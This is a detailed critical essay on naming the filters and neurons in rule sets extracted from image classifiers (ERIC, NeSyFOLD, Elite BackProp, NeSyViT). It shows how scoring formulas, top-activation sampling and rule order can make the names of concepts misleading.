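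These figures show that strong responses matter more, since the top 15 images had almost nine times as much effect as 15 average ones would have. But binarisation removes this advantage, because a condition is just as true for an image with a total of 4.1 as for one with a total of 30. So the strongest images are probably an even worse guide to a rule set than to the original network.

A filter can also respond to different things at different strengths. In the same network, Oikarinen and Weng found a filter that responded most strongly to images of snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Someone who looked at its top ten images would name it "snow", but with a threshold at the average response, `snow(X)` could be true of many images of dogs.

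Such filters may be common. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco divided each unit's responses into five ranges and searched for the combination of up to three concepts that best matched each. One unit matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. They inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85 per cent responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in the full range. An earlier study that looked only at the highest responses found 31 per cent. Some increase is inevitable when each unit has five chances to match something unrelated, and the researchers warn that their judgments are subjective. They also found a milder pattern, in which weaker responses match general things such as buildings or sky and stronger ones match more specific objects. A name based on the strongest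 responses would then be too narrow for most images that satisfy the condition.

People who have seen the images that activate a unit most are also poor at predicting its response to ordinary ones. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports an experiment in which more than 1,900 participants studied the images that activated a unit most and least, then judged which of two new images activated it more. They were right about 80 per cent of the time (chance was 50) when the new images were also extreme, but their performance dropped sharply when the images were less extreme. The participants had no words to help them, but they had more evidence than Townsend and colleagues used for naming, because they also saw the weakest images.

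Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested the names more directly. Zhou and colleagues had counted a unit as an object detector if more than 75 per cent of the 60 images that activated it most strongly fitted its name. Gale and colleagues instead looked at a unit's responses to all the images, mainly in AlexNet, an older network. Even the most selective units missed many images of their object, responded to many images without it, or both. They found the same problem in a few supposed object detectors from other networks, including VGG16, the design that ERIC used. Most of these tests used whole classes of object, so they may underrate a filter that detects only a part, such as a wheel, but they do show that a high score on the top 60 images does not guarantee a good detector.

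Researchers who evaluate automatic naming methods have raised the same objection to asking people whether a description fits the top images. *CoSy* (2024) points out that the images that activate a unit most strongly may not represent its overall behaviour. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) adds that such ratings do not test whether everything that fits the description activates the unit. For a rule set, a simple improvement would be to show the person choosing the name some images from just above and just below the threshold.

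### Distinctions without names

Townsend and colleagues planned to automate the naming of filters. They argue that the words matter less than the distinctions between the sets of images that activate the filters most strongly. The training data had only three class labels, none of which separated streets with crowds from streets with cars, but the network learned filters that seem to separate them. A logic program can use them to approximate the network regardless of what the filters are named.

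This is a good defence of the rule set as an approximation, but it does not cover sentences such as "if there is grass but no trees, it must be a desert", which are what a reader takes away. Townsend and colleagues also need the names to explain the misclassified images. Without them, a reader would learn only that LW was active and SG was not, which does not explain why a forest was classified as a street.

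The distinctions are also less certain than they look, because they too come from the images that activate each filter most strongly. The "crowd" and "car" filters could share none of their top ten images even if both were active on nearly all the same street images. The rules are better evidence that filters differ. Rule 25 requires filter 28 to be active and filter 118 to be inactive, so the training images must include some on which only one of the "tree trunk" and "tree tops" filters is active.

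Townsend and colleagues also suggest that some filters detect things that have no word yet. They give filter 269 as a possible example, since it may detect a regularity that people do not notice. Methods that choose names from a fixed list cannot express such a concept, and one reason to extract rules is to discover concepts that are new to people.

A new word would have an advantage over "TreesMisc" because readers would know to look it up. "TreesMisc" can be mistaken for a statement about trees, and the translation of rule 17 uses it as one. But a new word needs a definition, and the ten strongest images would be a poor one. Filter 269 may also respond to several unrelated things, in which case there is no new concept to name.

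Townsend later worked on a fuller way of choosing names, described in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ngan, Garcez and Townsend, 2022). The method plots a filter's total for every training image, with a line at the threshold, and compares the images at the two ends. It also combines the feature maps of the ten strongest images to show where the filter responds. In a network that classified faces as male or female, one filter responded around the jaw, with angular jaws at the top of the plot and rounder ones at the bottom. The comparison also shows what the filter's negation means, in this case a round jaw. However, the images still come from the extremes, and the combined maps are useful only because every face looks straight at the camera.

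Ngan and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays and found a filter that seemed to respond to how grey the image was. It appeared in a rule for diagnosing COVID-19. An ordinary word was enough to name the filter, although the name made no medical sense. The healthy and COVID-19 X-rays came from different collections, so the network may have used greyness to tell the collections apart. The rule sets for this task had an average accuracy of 98.6 per cent, which did not reveal the problem.

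## NeSyFOLD: names computed from labelled image regions

Townsend and colleagues wanted to automate the naming of filters, and NeSyFOLD does so. It uses photographs in which people have already outlined and labelled the objects. For each filter, a program finds the regions the filter responds to and looks up which objects are there. This saves a lot of work, and nobody has to decide whether "grey" or "road" is the better word. But the names depend on a scoring formula that favours large objects, and on the words people used to label the photographs.

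### Learning the rules

Padalkar and colleagues start with a trained network of the same design as ERIC's and binarise its filters' responses to every training image. Each filter's threshold is 0.6 times its average norm plus 0.7 times the standard deviation, so the threshold is above the average only if the standard deviation is more than about 0.57 times the average. A filter that responds weakly to most images and strongly to a few has a large standard deviation, so it counts as active only when it responds strongly. A filter that responds about equally to every image has a threshold well below its average, so it counts as active on nearly all of them.

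With three kinds of room and 4,000 training images of each, the binarisation table has 12,000 rows and 512 columns of ones and zeros. New images go through the same steps with the thresholds from training.

FOLD-SE-M then learns default rules from the table. Wang and Gupta (2022) designed the algorithm to keep the number of rules small however large the data set is. It adds conditions to a rule one at a time, choosing them with a measure that *FOLD-SE* introduced, called Magic Gini Impurity. The "tail" setting sets the minimum number of training examples a rule must cover, which prevents rules that fit only a handful of odd images. The "ratio" setting limits how many wrong examples the main part of a rule may cover for each right one, and the exceptions then have to remove the wrong ones.

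The ratio affects how much a reader can learn from the main part of a rule. For five kinds of room, Padalkar and colleagues set it to 5, which allows five wrong images for each right one. The resulting rule set in their preprint has nine main rules and 50 exceptions. One main rule classifies an image as a dining room if `cabinet4` is active, and another classifies it as a kitchen if `chair4` is active. Each of these two rules has two exceptions.

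Someone who skipped the exceptions would conclude that cabinets indicate a dining room and chairs indicate a kitchen, which seems the wrong way round. The names could still be correct, because a filter that detects chairs perfectly can appear in a rule for kitchens if the exceptions remove most of the dining rooms.

### From labelled pixels to a name

The labels come from ADE20K, a collection of photographs with segmentation masks, in which every pixel carries the name of the object it belongs to. The collection has a few such photographs for each kind of scene that Padalkar and colleagues wanted to name filters for. Their program names a filter in five steps:

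1. It finds the ten labelled photographs with the highest norms for that filter.
2. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph and uses it as a stencil, so that only the region where the filter responded stays visible.
3. For each concept in the segmentation mask, it calculates the share of the visible region that the concept takes up.
4. It adds up each concept's shares over the ten photographs and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1.
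5. It names the filter after the concept with the highest score, together with any others whose scores are within a set margin of it.

In the paper's example, filter 12 scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for door and 0.1 for drawer. With a margin of 0.1, only "door" is close enough to "cabinets" to be included, so the name is `cabinets1_door1`.

The program sets no minimum score, so every filter in the rule set gets a name. If a filter's visible regions are spread over a dozen objects, the best score might be only 0.12, but nothing in the rule distinguishes the winning word from one that scored 0.9. By contrast, when Townsend and colleagues couldn't tell what a filter detected, they called it "TreesMisc". Like them, the program uses only the strongest responses, so it ignores images near the threshold.

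### Why large objects win

Padalkar and colleagues call their score intersection over union, but their formula divides the overlap between the visible region and the object by the area of the visible region alone, rather than by the total area the two cover. This makes the score a kind of precision, measured in pixels, and it does not measure how much of the object lies outside the region.

Suppose a filter responds to a 1,000-pixel region of a bathroom photograph, and the region contains 500 pixels of wall and 300 of bathtub. The whole photograph has 10,000 pixels of wall but only 320 of bathtub.

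| | Wall | Bathtub |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the photograph | 10,000 | 320 |
| Pixels in the visible region | 500 | 300 |
| NeSyFOLD's score | 500 / 1,000 = 0.50 | 300 / 1,000 = 0.30 |
| Intersection over union | 500 / 10,500 = 0.05 | 300 / 1,020 = 0.29 |

NeSyFOLD's score gives the name "wall", although the region covers 94 per cent of the bathtub and only 5 per cent of the wall. Intersection over union gives "bathtub".

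Large objects have an advantage because they take up much of even a randomly chosen region. The input images are 224 × 224 pixels (50,176 in total), so a random region would be about 20 per cent wall and 0.6 per cent bathtub on average. The region in the example has 2.5 times as much wall as that and 47 times as much bathtub. Dividing each concept's score by its share of the photograph would therefore be another way to correct the bias.

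The coarse feature map makes the problem worse. In this network design, the last convolutional layer divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid of squares, each covering 256 pixels. The bathtub in the example is only slightly larger than one square. Once the program enlarges the map, the visible region will almost certainly extend past the edge of a small object onto whatever is behind it, which indoors is often a wall.

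Faint responses may add more background. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2023) uses the same kind of score and specifies that it counts every nonzero pixel, so a pixel where the filter barely responded counts as much as one where it responded most strongly.

Adding up the shares over ten photographs also favours things that appear in all of them. Suppose a filter responds to bathtubs in five photographs and to sinks in the other five. The bathtub or sink always takes up 55 per cent of the visible region, and the wall takes up the remaining 45. After rescaling, "wall" scores 0.45, while "bathtub" and "sink" score 0.275 each. The filter is named "wall", even though the wall was never the largest part of the region.

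Intersection over union can also mislead, since it might give a filter that responds only to taps a low score for "sink" because the filter ignores the rest of the sink. But it would not produce the name "wall" merely because wall fills much of the image. The choice of formula matters beyond NeSyFOLD because researchers later used the same algorithm to name parts of a transformer, a different kind of network.

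### Naming groups of filters

Several filters often respond to the same thing, so Padalkar and Gupta developed NeSyFOLD-G, a version in which each condition stands for a group of filters. For each filter, they take the ten images that activate it most and compare its feature maps on those images with the maps of every other filter. They use cosine similarity, which is high when two maps have their large values in the same places, even if one map's values are much larger overall. For the rule sets they published with names, they added a filter to the group if its average similarity was above 0.8.

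Every filter starts its own group, so there are as many groups as filters, and a filter can belong to several. A group is active if the average norm of its filters exceeds a threshold, which Padalkar and Gupta calculate with the same formula as before.

Grouping makes the rule sets smaller. For bathrooms and bedrooms, the average number of conditions fell from 28 to 11 while fidelity stayed at 0.93. For five kinds of room, the average number of conditions fell from 131 to 83.

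Grouping filters also makes a name harder to interpret, because a filter's influence on the name can differ from its influence on whether the group is active. To name a group, the program calculates the concept scores for each filter separately and then averages them, so every filter counts equally. But whether the group is active depends on the average norm, which filters with large norms affect more.

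Suppose a group has three filters, with typical norms of 60, 6 and 6. The strong filter scores 0.55 for bathtub and 0.45 for wall, while each weak filter scores 0.40 for bathtub and 0.60 for wall. The average scores are 0.55 for wall and 0.45 for bathtub, so the group is named "wall". But the strong filter contributes 83 per cent of the total norm, so the condition mostly follows a filter that would be named "bathtub" on its own.

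Padalkar and Gupta found a different problem in their rules for bathrooms and bedrooms. Two rules relied on groups named `wall1` and `wall3`, although both kinds of room have walls. They suspect these groups detect patterns typical of bathroom walls, possibly tiles. The people who labelled the photographs had marked the pixels as "wall", so the program could not have chosen "tiles" with any formula. Padalkar and Gupta suggest naming such groups by hand.

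NeSyFOLD has the same difficulty with single filters. One of its rule sets for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens includes the rule `target(X,'bathroom') :- wall2(X)`. Most readers will guess that `wall2` can't mean just any wall, and some will think of tiles. They base that guess on their knowledge of bathrooms, so it isn't evidence of what the filter detects. Someone using the same method on medical scans may not know enough to guess.

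Some data sets have no suitable labels. Padalkar and colleagues also extracted rules for 43 kinds of German traffic sign, with an average of 418 conditions, but they had no segmentation masks for these images. They suggest that a program such as SegGPT could draw the masks, or that people could label only the images that activate each filter most.

### What the numbers mean

The number in `bed2` only distinguishes the filter from one already called `bed1`. It doesn't mean there are two beds, or that the filter is second best at detecting them. The two filters might respond to pillows and headboards, to beds seen from the side and from the front, or to much the same thing with different thresholds.

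This becomes a serious problem when many filters share a word. Padalkar and colleagues published a rule set for desert roads, forest roads and streets in which 15 of the 18 filters are called "building". Apart from the exceptions, the ten main rules use only these "building" filters. In the first three, `building11` indicates a street, `building9` a forest road and `building5` a desert road, though the rules for forest and desert roads also have exceptions.

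A reader can't learn from this how the classifier distinguishes a desert from a street. Yet on these three classes, NeSyFOLD achieved an average fidelity of 0.94, its highest on any of the data sets. The filters evidently carry information about how the scenes differ, which the names omit.

The published rules don't show why so many filters were named "building". Buildings take up much of a street photograph, so the scoring formula may be partly responsible. The labelled photographs may also have included many more streets than deserts. If so, the ten photographs that activated a desert filter most could have been mainly streets, even though the filter responded more weakly to them than to real deserts. Checking which photographs the program used to name `building5` would settle this.

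Numbered names can also make a rule look contradictory. In an earlier workshop paper, Padalkar and colleagues gave a rule for forest roads with the conditions `not trees2(X)` and `trees3(X)`. Read as English, the rule requires an image to have both no trees and some trees. A reader who notices this at least knows that one of the names is too broad.

It is easier to miss the problem when the contradiction is spread over several exceptions. A rule for kitchens from the same paper requires `cabinet1` to be active and has three exceptions:

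- `ab1` applies if `cabinet4` and `cabinet8` are both inactive.
- `ab2` applies if `bed1` is active and `cabinet2` is inactive.
- `ab3` applies if `countertop1_toilet1_sink1` is active and both `cabinet5` and `cabinet6` are inactive.

Padalkar and colleagues translate this rule to mean that a kitchen has cabinets, no bed and no combination of countertop, toilet and sink. But the rule allows `bed1` to be active as long as `cabinet2` is active too, so it doesn't exclude beds. If a reader ignores the numbers in the names and takes every "cabinet" condition to mean that there is a cabinet, none of the exceptions can apply to an image with one, and the rule reduces to "a room with a cabinet is a kitchen". Their translation sounds more sensible than either reading, but it doesn't match the program.

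In the published rule set for bathrooms and bedrooms, the fourth rule classifies an image as a bathroom if `bed3` is inactive, and the fifth classifies an image as a bedroom under the same condition, so the fifth rule can never apply. FOLD-SE-M may have learned a useless rule, or two filters may have received the same name by mistake. The original filter numbers would show which, but the names have replaced them.

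### "And" or "or"

Joined names such as `cabinets1_door1` don't show whether they mean all of the listed objects or any one of them. Padalkar and colleagues read `countertop1_toilet1_sink1` as a combination of all three objects, but in the same paper they read `house5_building2` as "house/building", meaning either, although the same algorithm produced both names.

The algorithm adds up each concept's scores across photographs before choosing the name, so it doesn't distinguish a filter that responds to two concepts together from one that responds to them separately. Suppose a filter responds to a region that is half sink and half toilet in all ten photographs. Both concepts score 0.5, so the name is `sink1_toilet1`. Another filter that responds only to sinks in five photographs and only to toilets in the other five would get the same scores and the same name. The first filter could reasonably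 be described as "sink and toilet" and the second as "sink or toilet". Publishing the separate scores for the ten photographs as well would help, because they would distinguish the two filters.

Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a group called `cabinet4_wall5` detects cabinets and walls separately or detects places where a cabinet meets a wall.

The difference matters more when the condition is negated. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images contain both a sink and a toilet, 150 contain only a sink, and 50 contain only a toilet. "Not (sink and toilet)" is true of 800 images, while "not (sink or toilet)" is true of 600. A reader who chooses the wrong interpretation will be wrong about the 200 images that contain just one of the objects.

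The margin determines how many of these joined names there are. In the earlier example, where wall scores 0.45 and bathtub and sink score 0.275 each, a margin of 0.05 names the filter `wall1`, while a margin of 0.2 gives the same filter a name with all three words. A longer name shows only that someone chose a larger margin or that the scores were close together, not that the analysis was more careful.

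### Elite BackProp

Training can also make a network's filters easier to name. *Elite BackProp* (Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, 2021) describes a training method that makes each class depend on a small number of filters. The method keeps a running total of how strongly each filter responds to images of each class. The filters with the highest totals for a class, perhaps the top five, become its elite. When any other filter responds to an image of that class, the method adds a penalty to the error that training minimizes.

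The penalty depends on how close the filter came to joining the elite. Suppose the fifth filter for kitchens has a total of 200. For a filter with a total of 180, the penalty is its response to a kitchen multiplied by 180/200, or 0.9. For a filter with a total of 20, the factor is 0.1. Elite filters have no penalty. Training therefore puts the most pressure on filters that just missed the elite to respond less, and the network learns to classify kitchens with fewer active filters.

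A filter can be in the elite of several classes. Kasioumis and colleagues hope this will encourage networks to use one filter for trees in every kind of scene rather than a separate one for each. On photographs of forest roads, highways and streets, rules from a network trained this way used 12 different filters, compared with 44 after ordinary training. Fidelity rose from 82 to 90 per cent.

Padalkar and colleagues retrained their networks with Elite BackProp and extracted the rules again. The table gives averages over seven data sets. Size is the total number of conditions.

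| | Fidelity | Accuracy | Filters used | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERIC | 0.70 | 0.72 | 71 | 211 |
| NeSyFOLD | 0.78 | 0.75 | 63 | 120 |
| NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp | 0.80 | 0.78 | 20 | 36 |

The fidelity column makes ERIC look worse than it should. Padalkar and colleagues took ERIC's results from earlier papers, which gave no fidelity for two of the seven data sets, and NeSyFOLD did well on both. On the five data sets with fidelity figures for all three methods, the averages are 0.70, 0.73 and 0.77. The reduction in size is much clearer because it is based on all seven data sets.

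Elite BackProp also changes the network, so the fidelity of 0.80 presumably measures agreement with the retrained version. That is fine for someone building a new classifier, but the short explanation it produces would not describe the original network for someone trying to understand one already in use.

The names seem to improve as well. These are the first rules for each class in the two published rule sets for roads, which both use a margin of 0.05:

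| Class label | Ordinary training | Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|
| Street | `building11` | `building1` |
| Forest road | `building9`, `not ab1`, `not ab2` | `trees1` |
| Desert road | `building5`, `not ab3` | `sky2` |

The rules on the right are far easier to understand, and average fidelity on these classes was nearly as high (0.92 compared with 0.94). Padalkar and colleagues attribute such improvements to filters that respond to smaller, more specific regions. This would help the naming algorithm, because a smaller region usually contains less background.

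However, Elite BackProp uses no information about objects during training. It rewards filters for being active on few classes, and a filter can be active on few classes without matching any word. "Sky" is an odd sign of a desert road, since streets and forest roads have sky too. The rule may work because the rules above it have already classified most street and forest images. Or the filter may detect something narrower, such as a wide, empty horizon, and "sky" may be the largest labelled thing in the region.

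### The adherence test

Padalkar and colleagues recognise that a rule set is much less interpretable if its filters don't match their names, and they checked by hand whether the filters did. They used one NeSyFOLD rule set and one Elite BackProp rule set for each of three groups of scenes, and named the filters with margins of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. For test images that the rules classified correctly, they found the rule that applied and its active filters, then looked at the region of the image where each filter responded. They counted a filter as matching its name for that image if they could see at least one of the name's concepts in that region.

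The average percentages appear only in a graph. Adherence rose with the margin and was higher on average for the networks trained with Elite BackProp.

A larger margin can add words to a name but never removes any, and a name adheres to a region if any one of its concepts is visible there. Suppose cabinets are visible in 60 per cent of a filter's regions and doors in 50 per cent. If the two are independent, `cabinets1_door1` will adhere in 80 per cent. The rise in adherence with the margin is therefore not evidence that larger margins give better names. Because the test treats every joined name as "or", it also can't support reading `countertop1_toilet1_sink1` as a combination.

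Leaving misclassified images out of the test hides some of the errors that matter most. Suppose a filter named "bathtub" is active on 100 photographs of bathrooms with visible bathtubs and on 25 of white kitchens, so the rules classify the kitchens as bathrooms. The test includes only the 100 bathrooms, so the name gets a perfect score, although its precision over all 125 images is 80 per cent.

Like the naming algorithm, the test is biased toward large objects. A region in a photograph of a room will often include some wall, so a filter named "wall" will usually pass, whether it detects walls, tiles or the edges of beds. Padalkar and colleagues could have checked for this by swapping the names of different filters and repeating the test. If "wall" fitted the regions of a filter named "bed" almost as often as those of its own filter, its high score would be little evidence that its own filter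 detects walls.

The result for Elite BackProp is more convincing. Its names contained fewer concepts on average at every margin, which should have made a match in the image less likely, but adherence was still higher. Longer names therefore can't explain the difference, though broader names might, since a filter called "sky" will pass on most outdoor photographs.

### Writing a rule for beaches

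The workshop paper includes a test in which the names had to do some work. Padalkar and colleagues trained a network on deserts, highways and lakes, extracted the rules and named the filters. They then wrote a rule of their own for a class the network had not been trained on:

`target(X,'beach') :- sand(X), water(X).`

Of 1,000 beach photographs, 690 satisfied the rule. Padalkar and colleagues conclude that individual filters can be used to detect objects. Unlike the adherence test, this experiment counted the failures and used the names to predict what the filters would do on a new kind of scene.

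But they applied the rule only to photographs of beaches, so the 69 per cent figure measures recall. A rule with no conditions would have accepted all 1,000. To measure precision, they would also have needed to apply the rule to photographs of lakes, deserts and highways and count how many it classified as beaches.

Even a low error rate on those scenes would leave some doubt about the names, since the "sand" filter might respond to any pale ground. Pebble beaches would help test this, because a filter that detects sand should be inactive on them.

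## NeSyViT: accurate rules with misleading names

Every filter in NeSyFOLD has a feature map, which shows where in an image the filter responded. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, used the same naming algorithm on a vision transformer, whose final neurons have no such map. Their system, NeSyViT, is more accurate than NeSyFOLD and has shorter rules, but many of its names are wrong. In some cases, the published rules and accuracy figures show this without any images.

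### From patches to 128 neurons

A convolutional filter responds to one local area of an image at a time. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a vector. The version that Padalkar and Gupta used divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches. In each of the network's 12 layers, an operation called self-attention mixes information from all the patches into every patch's vector, so a bathtub in one corner can immediately affect the vector for a piece of ceiling in another. The network calculates from the image how much weight each patch gets. An extra vector, which belongs to no patch, collects information from the whole image. An ordinary vision transformer uses the final version of this summary vector, which has 768 numbers, to choose the class label.

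NeSyViT replaces that last step with a layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron multiplies the 768 numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. A neuron is active if its value is above 0.5. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules from the table of ones and zeros, as in NeSyFOLD.

Training adjusts the network to reduce three penalties, or losses:

- The supervised contrastive loss is low when images of the same class have similar values across the 128 neurons and images of different classes have different ones.
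- The entropy loss is highest for a value of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each neuron towards a clear yes or no.
- The sparsity loss is the average of all the values, so it favours having few active neurons.

The only labels these losses use are class labels. Training therefore never tells the network whether a photograph contains a bed.

### Accuracy and size

The table gives Padalkar and Gupta's results, averaged over five training runs. Size is again the number of conditions.

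| Classes | NeSyViT accuracy (%) | Ordinary transformer (%) | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 100 | 99 | 2 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 99 | 98 | 3 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 99 | 97 | 3 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 98 | 91 | 5 |
| Five kinds of room | 98 | 90 | 5 |
| Ten kinds of room | 94 | 76 | 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98 | 99 | 51 |
| Average | 98 | 92.9 | 11.9 |

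On the same data, NeSyFOLD's rule sets averaged 36 conditions even with Elite BackProp, and they were about 10 percentage points less accurate than the convolutional networks they came from. NeSyViT was 5 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary transformer.

The 18-point gain on ten kinds of room is remarkable, but the two networks had different training. Padalkar and Gupta trained the ordinary transformer with a standard classification loss, and they did not test their own three losses separately, so we can't tell which of the three produced the gain.

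NeSyViT's rules are the last step of the classifier, so they correctly describe which combinations of neurons lead to which class label. This avoids the fidelity concern that arises when a rule set imitates a separate network. The paper's abstract calls the rule sets "semantically meaningful", but Padalkar and Gupta write in the discussion of results that the naming is less reliable than the logic and that some names can be misleading.

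### Two rule sets for three rooms

Their warning is about this rule set for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, which appears in the main text:

`target(X,'bedroom') :- bed1(X).`

`target(X,'bathroom') :- not water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1(X).`

`target(X,'kitchen') :- refrigerator2(X).`

The second rule depends on the order of the rules. Most bedrooms have already satisfied the first rule, so a remaining room without kitchen equipment is probably a bathroom. Padalkar and Gupta looked at the five images that most strongly activated each of the three neurons. Neuron 106 consistently responded to beds, but neurons 43 and 105 responded to mixed features, so by their own account these two neurons have no clear concept to be named after.

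In the appendix, Padalkar and Gupta give a different rule set for the same three rooms, perhaps from another training run. Each of its rules has one negated condition:

| Order | Class label | Neuron that must be inactive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bedroom | `shower_screen1` |
| 2 | Bathroom | `refrigerator1_kitchen_island1_range1_countertop1_person1_wall1_air_conditioning1` |
| 3 | Kitchen | `bathtub1_mirror1` |

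In the appendix version, the first rule classifies every image as a bedroom unless `shower_screen1` is active. The test set had 1,000 images of each class, and if this rule set is about as accurate as the average, it misclassified about 30 of the 3,000. The neuron must then be active on at least 970 of the 1,000 kitchens, since the others would be classified as bedrooms. Even if every bathroom had a shower screen, the name's precision could be no higher than about 51 per cent. "Not a bedroom" would describe the neuron much better.

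The second rule's seven-part name is inaccurate whether it means any of the objects or all of them. If it means any of them, the rule can't classify an image with a wall as a bathroom. If it means all of them, the rule classifies almost every kitchen as a bathroom, because few kitchens have a refrigerator, an island, a range, a countertop, a person, a wall and an air conditioner all in view.

A summary can hide this problem. In their review of interpretability methods, Sawant and Krejčí illustrate NeSyViT with a rule that an image is a bathroom if the model detects no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. These are only the first three parts of the name in the appendix, which also includes person, wall and air conditioner. The shortened rule sounds like common sense, and the review does not mention the warning about misleading names. It does caution that extracted rules may only approximate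 what a network computes, but the larger problem for NeSyViT is what the conditions mean.

### Food carts, fireplaces and railings

The same check works on other rule sets in the appendix. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, the only rule for streets is:

`target(X,'street') :- food_cart1(X).`

At 99 per cent accuracy, at least 970 of the 1,000 streets must activate this neuron. Suppose 20 of them have a food cart. The name would then have a precision of about 2 per cent, however good its recall. A reader would wrongly expect an empty street to fail the condition. An auditor might also conclude that the classifier had learned a silly shortcut and add photographs of streets without food carts to the training data, even though the network doesn't have that problem.

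Among the rules for classifying five kinds of room, the only one for living rooms requires `fireplace1` to be active. The rules are 98 per cent accurate, which means 100 mistakes in 5,000 images, so at least 900 of the 1,000 living rooms must activate `fireplace1`, although many living rooms have no fireplace. The next rule classifies an image as a dining room if `bed2_railing1` is inactive. The rules check for kitchens later, so at least 900 of the 1,000 kitchens must activate `bed2_railing1`, although kitchens don't have beds and rarely have railings.

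The names in the two-room rule set are much more sensible. The rule set classifies an image as a bathroom if `bathroom_tiles1_shower_screen1` is active and as a bedroom if `bed1_duvet1` is active. Nearly all bedroom photographs show a bed and hardly any bathroom photographs do, so "bed" would be accurate on these images even if the neuron responded to bedrooms in general. Telling the two apart would require other pictures, such as an empty bedroom or a hospital ward.

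### Home offices with two kinds of bed

The rule set for ten kinds of room has 14 conditions and uses ten neurons. The appendix gives it with both names and neuron numbers:

| Order | Class label | Conditions with names | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bedroom | `bed1`, `not bed2` | 14, not 83 |
| 2 | Bathroom | `shower_screen1_mirror1` | 81 |
| 3 | Dining room | `tablecloth1_bar1`, `not work_surface1_front1_trash_can1` | 122, not 97 |
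| 4 | Office | `tablecloth1_bar1` | 122 |
| 5 | Living room | `shelves1`, `not table1_lectern1_floor2_top1` | 43, not 45 |
| 6 | Conference room | `shelves1` | 43 |
| 7 | Kitchen | `floor1` | 41 |
| 8 | Hotel room | `sofa1_seat1_armchair1_door1_wall1` | 50 |
| 9 | Home office | `bed1` | 14 |
| 10 | Waiting room | `bed2`, `not bathtub1` | 83, not 5 |

Rule 9 on its own classifies a room with a bed as a home office. But an image in which `bed1` is active and `bed2` is inactive already satisfies rule 1, so an image can reach rule 9 and satisfy it only if both neurons are active. Rules 2 to 8 must also have failed, which means that neurons 81, 122, 43, 41 and 50 are all inactive. Taken literally, a home office is then a room with two kinds of bed and no floor. Rule order therefore makes rule 9 stranger, unlike in the main text's example, where it made a strange rule sensible.

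A waiting room must have `bed2` active and `bed1` inactive, because otherwise rule 1 or rule 9 would have applied. The two "bed" neurons therefore work like a two-digit code:

| | Neuron 14 (`bed1`) | Neuron 83 (`bed2`) |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | Active | Inactive |
| Home office | Active | Active |
| Waiting room | Inactive | Active |

At 94 per cent accuracy, the rule set misclassifies about 600 of the 10,000 test images. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the classes, neuron 83 is active on at least 940 of the 1,000 waiting rooms and at least 940 of the 1,000 home offices, and inactive on at least 940 of the 1,000 bedrooms. The name "bed" is therefore close to the opposite of what a reader needs to know about this neuron. The name may still have a partial basis, because the rules don't determine whether neuron 83 is also active on hotel rooms, which have beds. If it is, some of the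 images that led the algorithm to choose the name may have been of hotel rooms.

The kitchen rule has a similar problem. Rule 7 cannot fire on correctly classified hotel rooms, home offices or waiting rooms, so `floor1` must be inactive on at least 2,400 of the 3,000 images of these rooms, even if all 600 mistakes were among them. Most of these images presumably show some floor.

Rule order helps with two of the names. An image can reach rule 4 with neuron 122 active only if neuron 97 is also active, so an office needs `work_surface1_front1_trash_can1` as well as `tablecloth1_bar1`. Similarly, a conference room needs `table1_lectern1_floor2_top1`. Work surfaces and lecterns suit these rooms, but someone who reads only the office and conference room rules will see tablecloths and shelves.

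The rules for desert roads, driveways and highways would be confusing even with perfect names. The first rule classifies an image as a highway if `buildings1` is inactive, so any image that reaches the fourth rule must have `buildings1` active. The fourth rule classifies an image as a highway if `buildings1` is active, so it applies to every remaining image, and the fifth rule, for desert roads, can never apply.

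### Why a street neuron might get the name "food cart"

Padalkar and Gupta attribute the misleading names to the transformer. They argue that its neurons often respond to several regions and concepts at once, which makes them harder to match with one concept than convolutional filters are.

The training method suggests another cause, which the paper does not test. The contrastive loss favours neurons that recognise whole classes, but the naming algorithm can choose only from the objects in the labelled photographs. If a neuron detects streets, photographs of streets will activate it most, and the algorithm will name it after an object in them.

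A small example shows how the loss works against a real bed detector. Take a photograph of a bedroom with a bed, and compare it with a bedroom where the bed is out of the frame and with a hotel room that has a bed. If *s* is the first photograph's similarity to the other bedroom and *t* is its similarity to the hotel room, a simple version of the loss is:

−log( e^*s* / (e^*s* + e^*t*) )

A neuron that detects beds makes the first photograph resemble the hotel room. In the extreme case, *s* is 0 and *t* is 1, which gives a loss of 1.31. If the neuron detects bedrooms instead, *s* is 1 and *t* is 0, and the loss falls to 0.31. Training will therefore tend towards the bedroom detector whenever the network can learn one.

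The sizes of the rule sets fit this explanation. The rules for two, three and five rooms used an average of two, three and five different neurons, and the rules for 43 traffic signs used 44, or about one neuron per class. With ten rooms, some neurons seem to detect groups of classes, as the code for bedrooms, home offices and waiting rooms shows. Padalkar and Gupta also write that their design encourages each neuron to be active mainly for images of a specific class.

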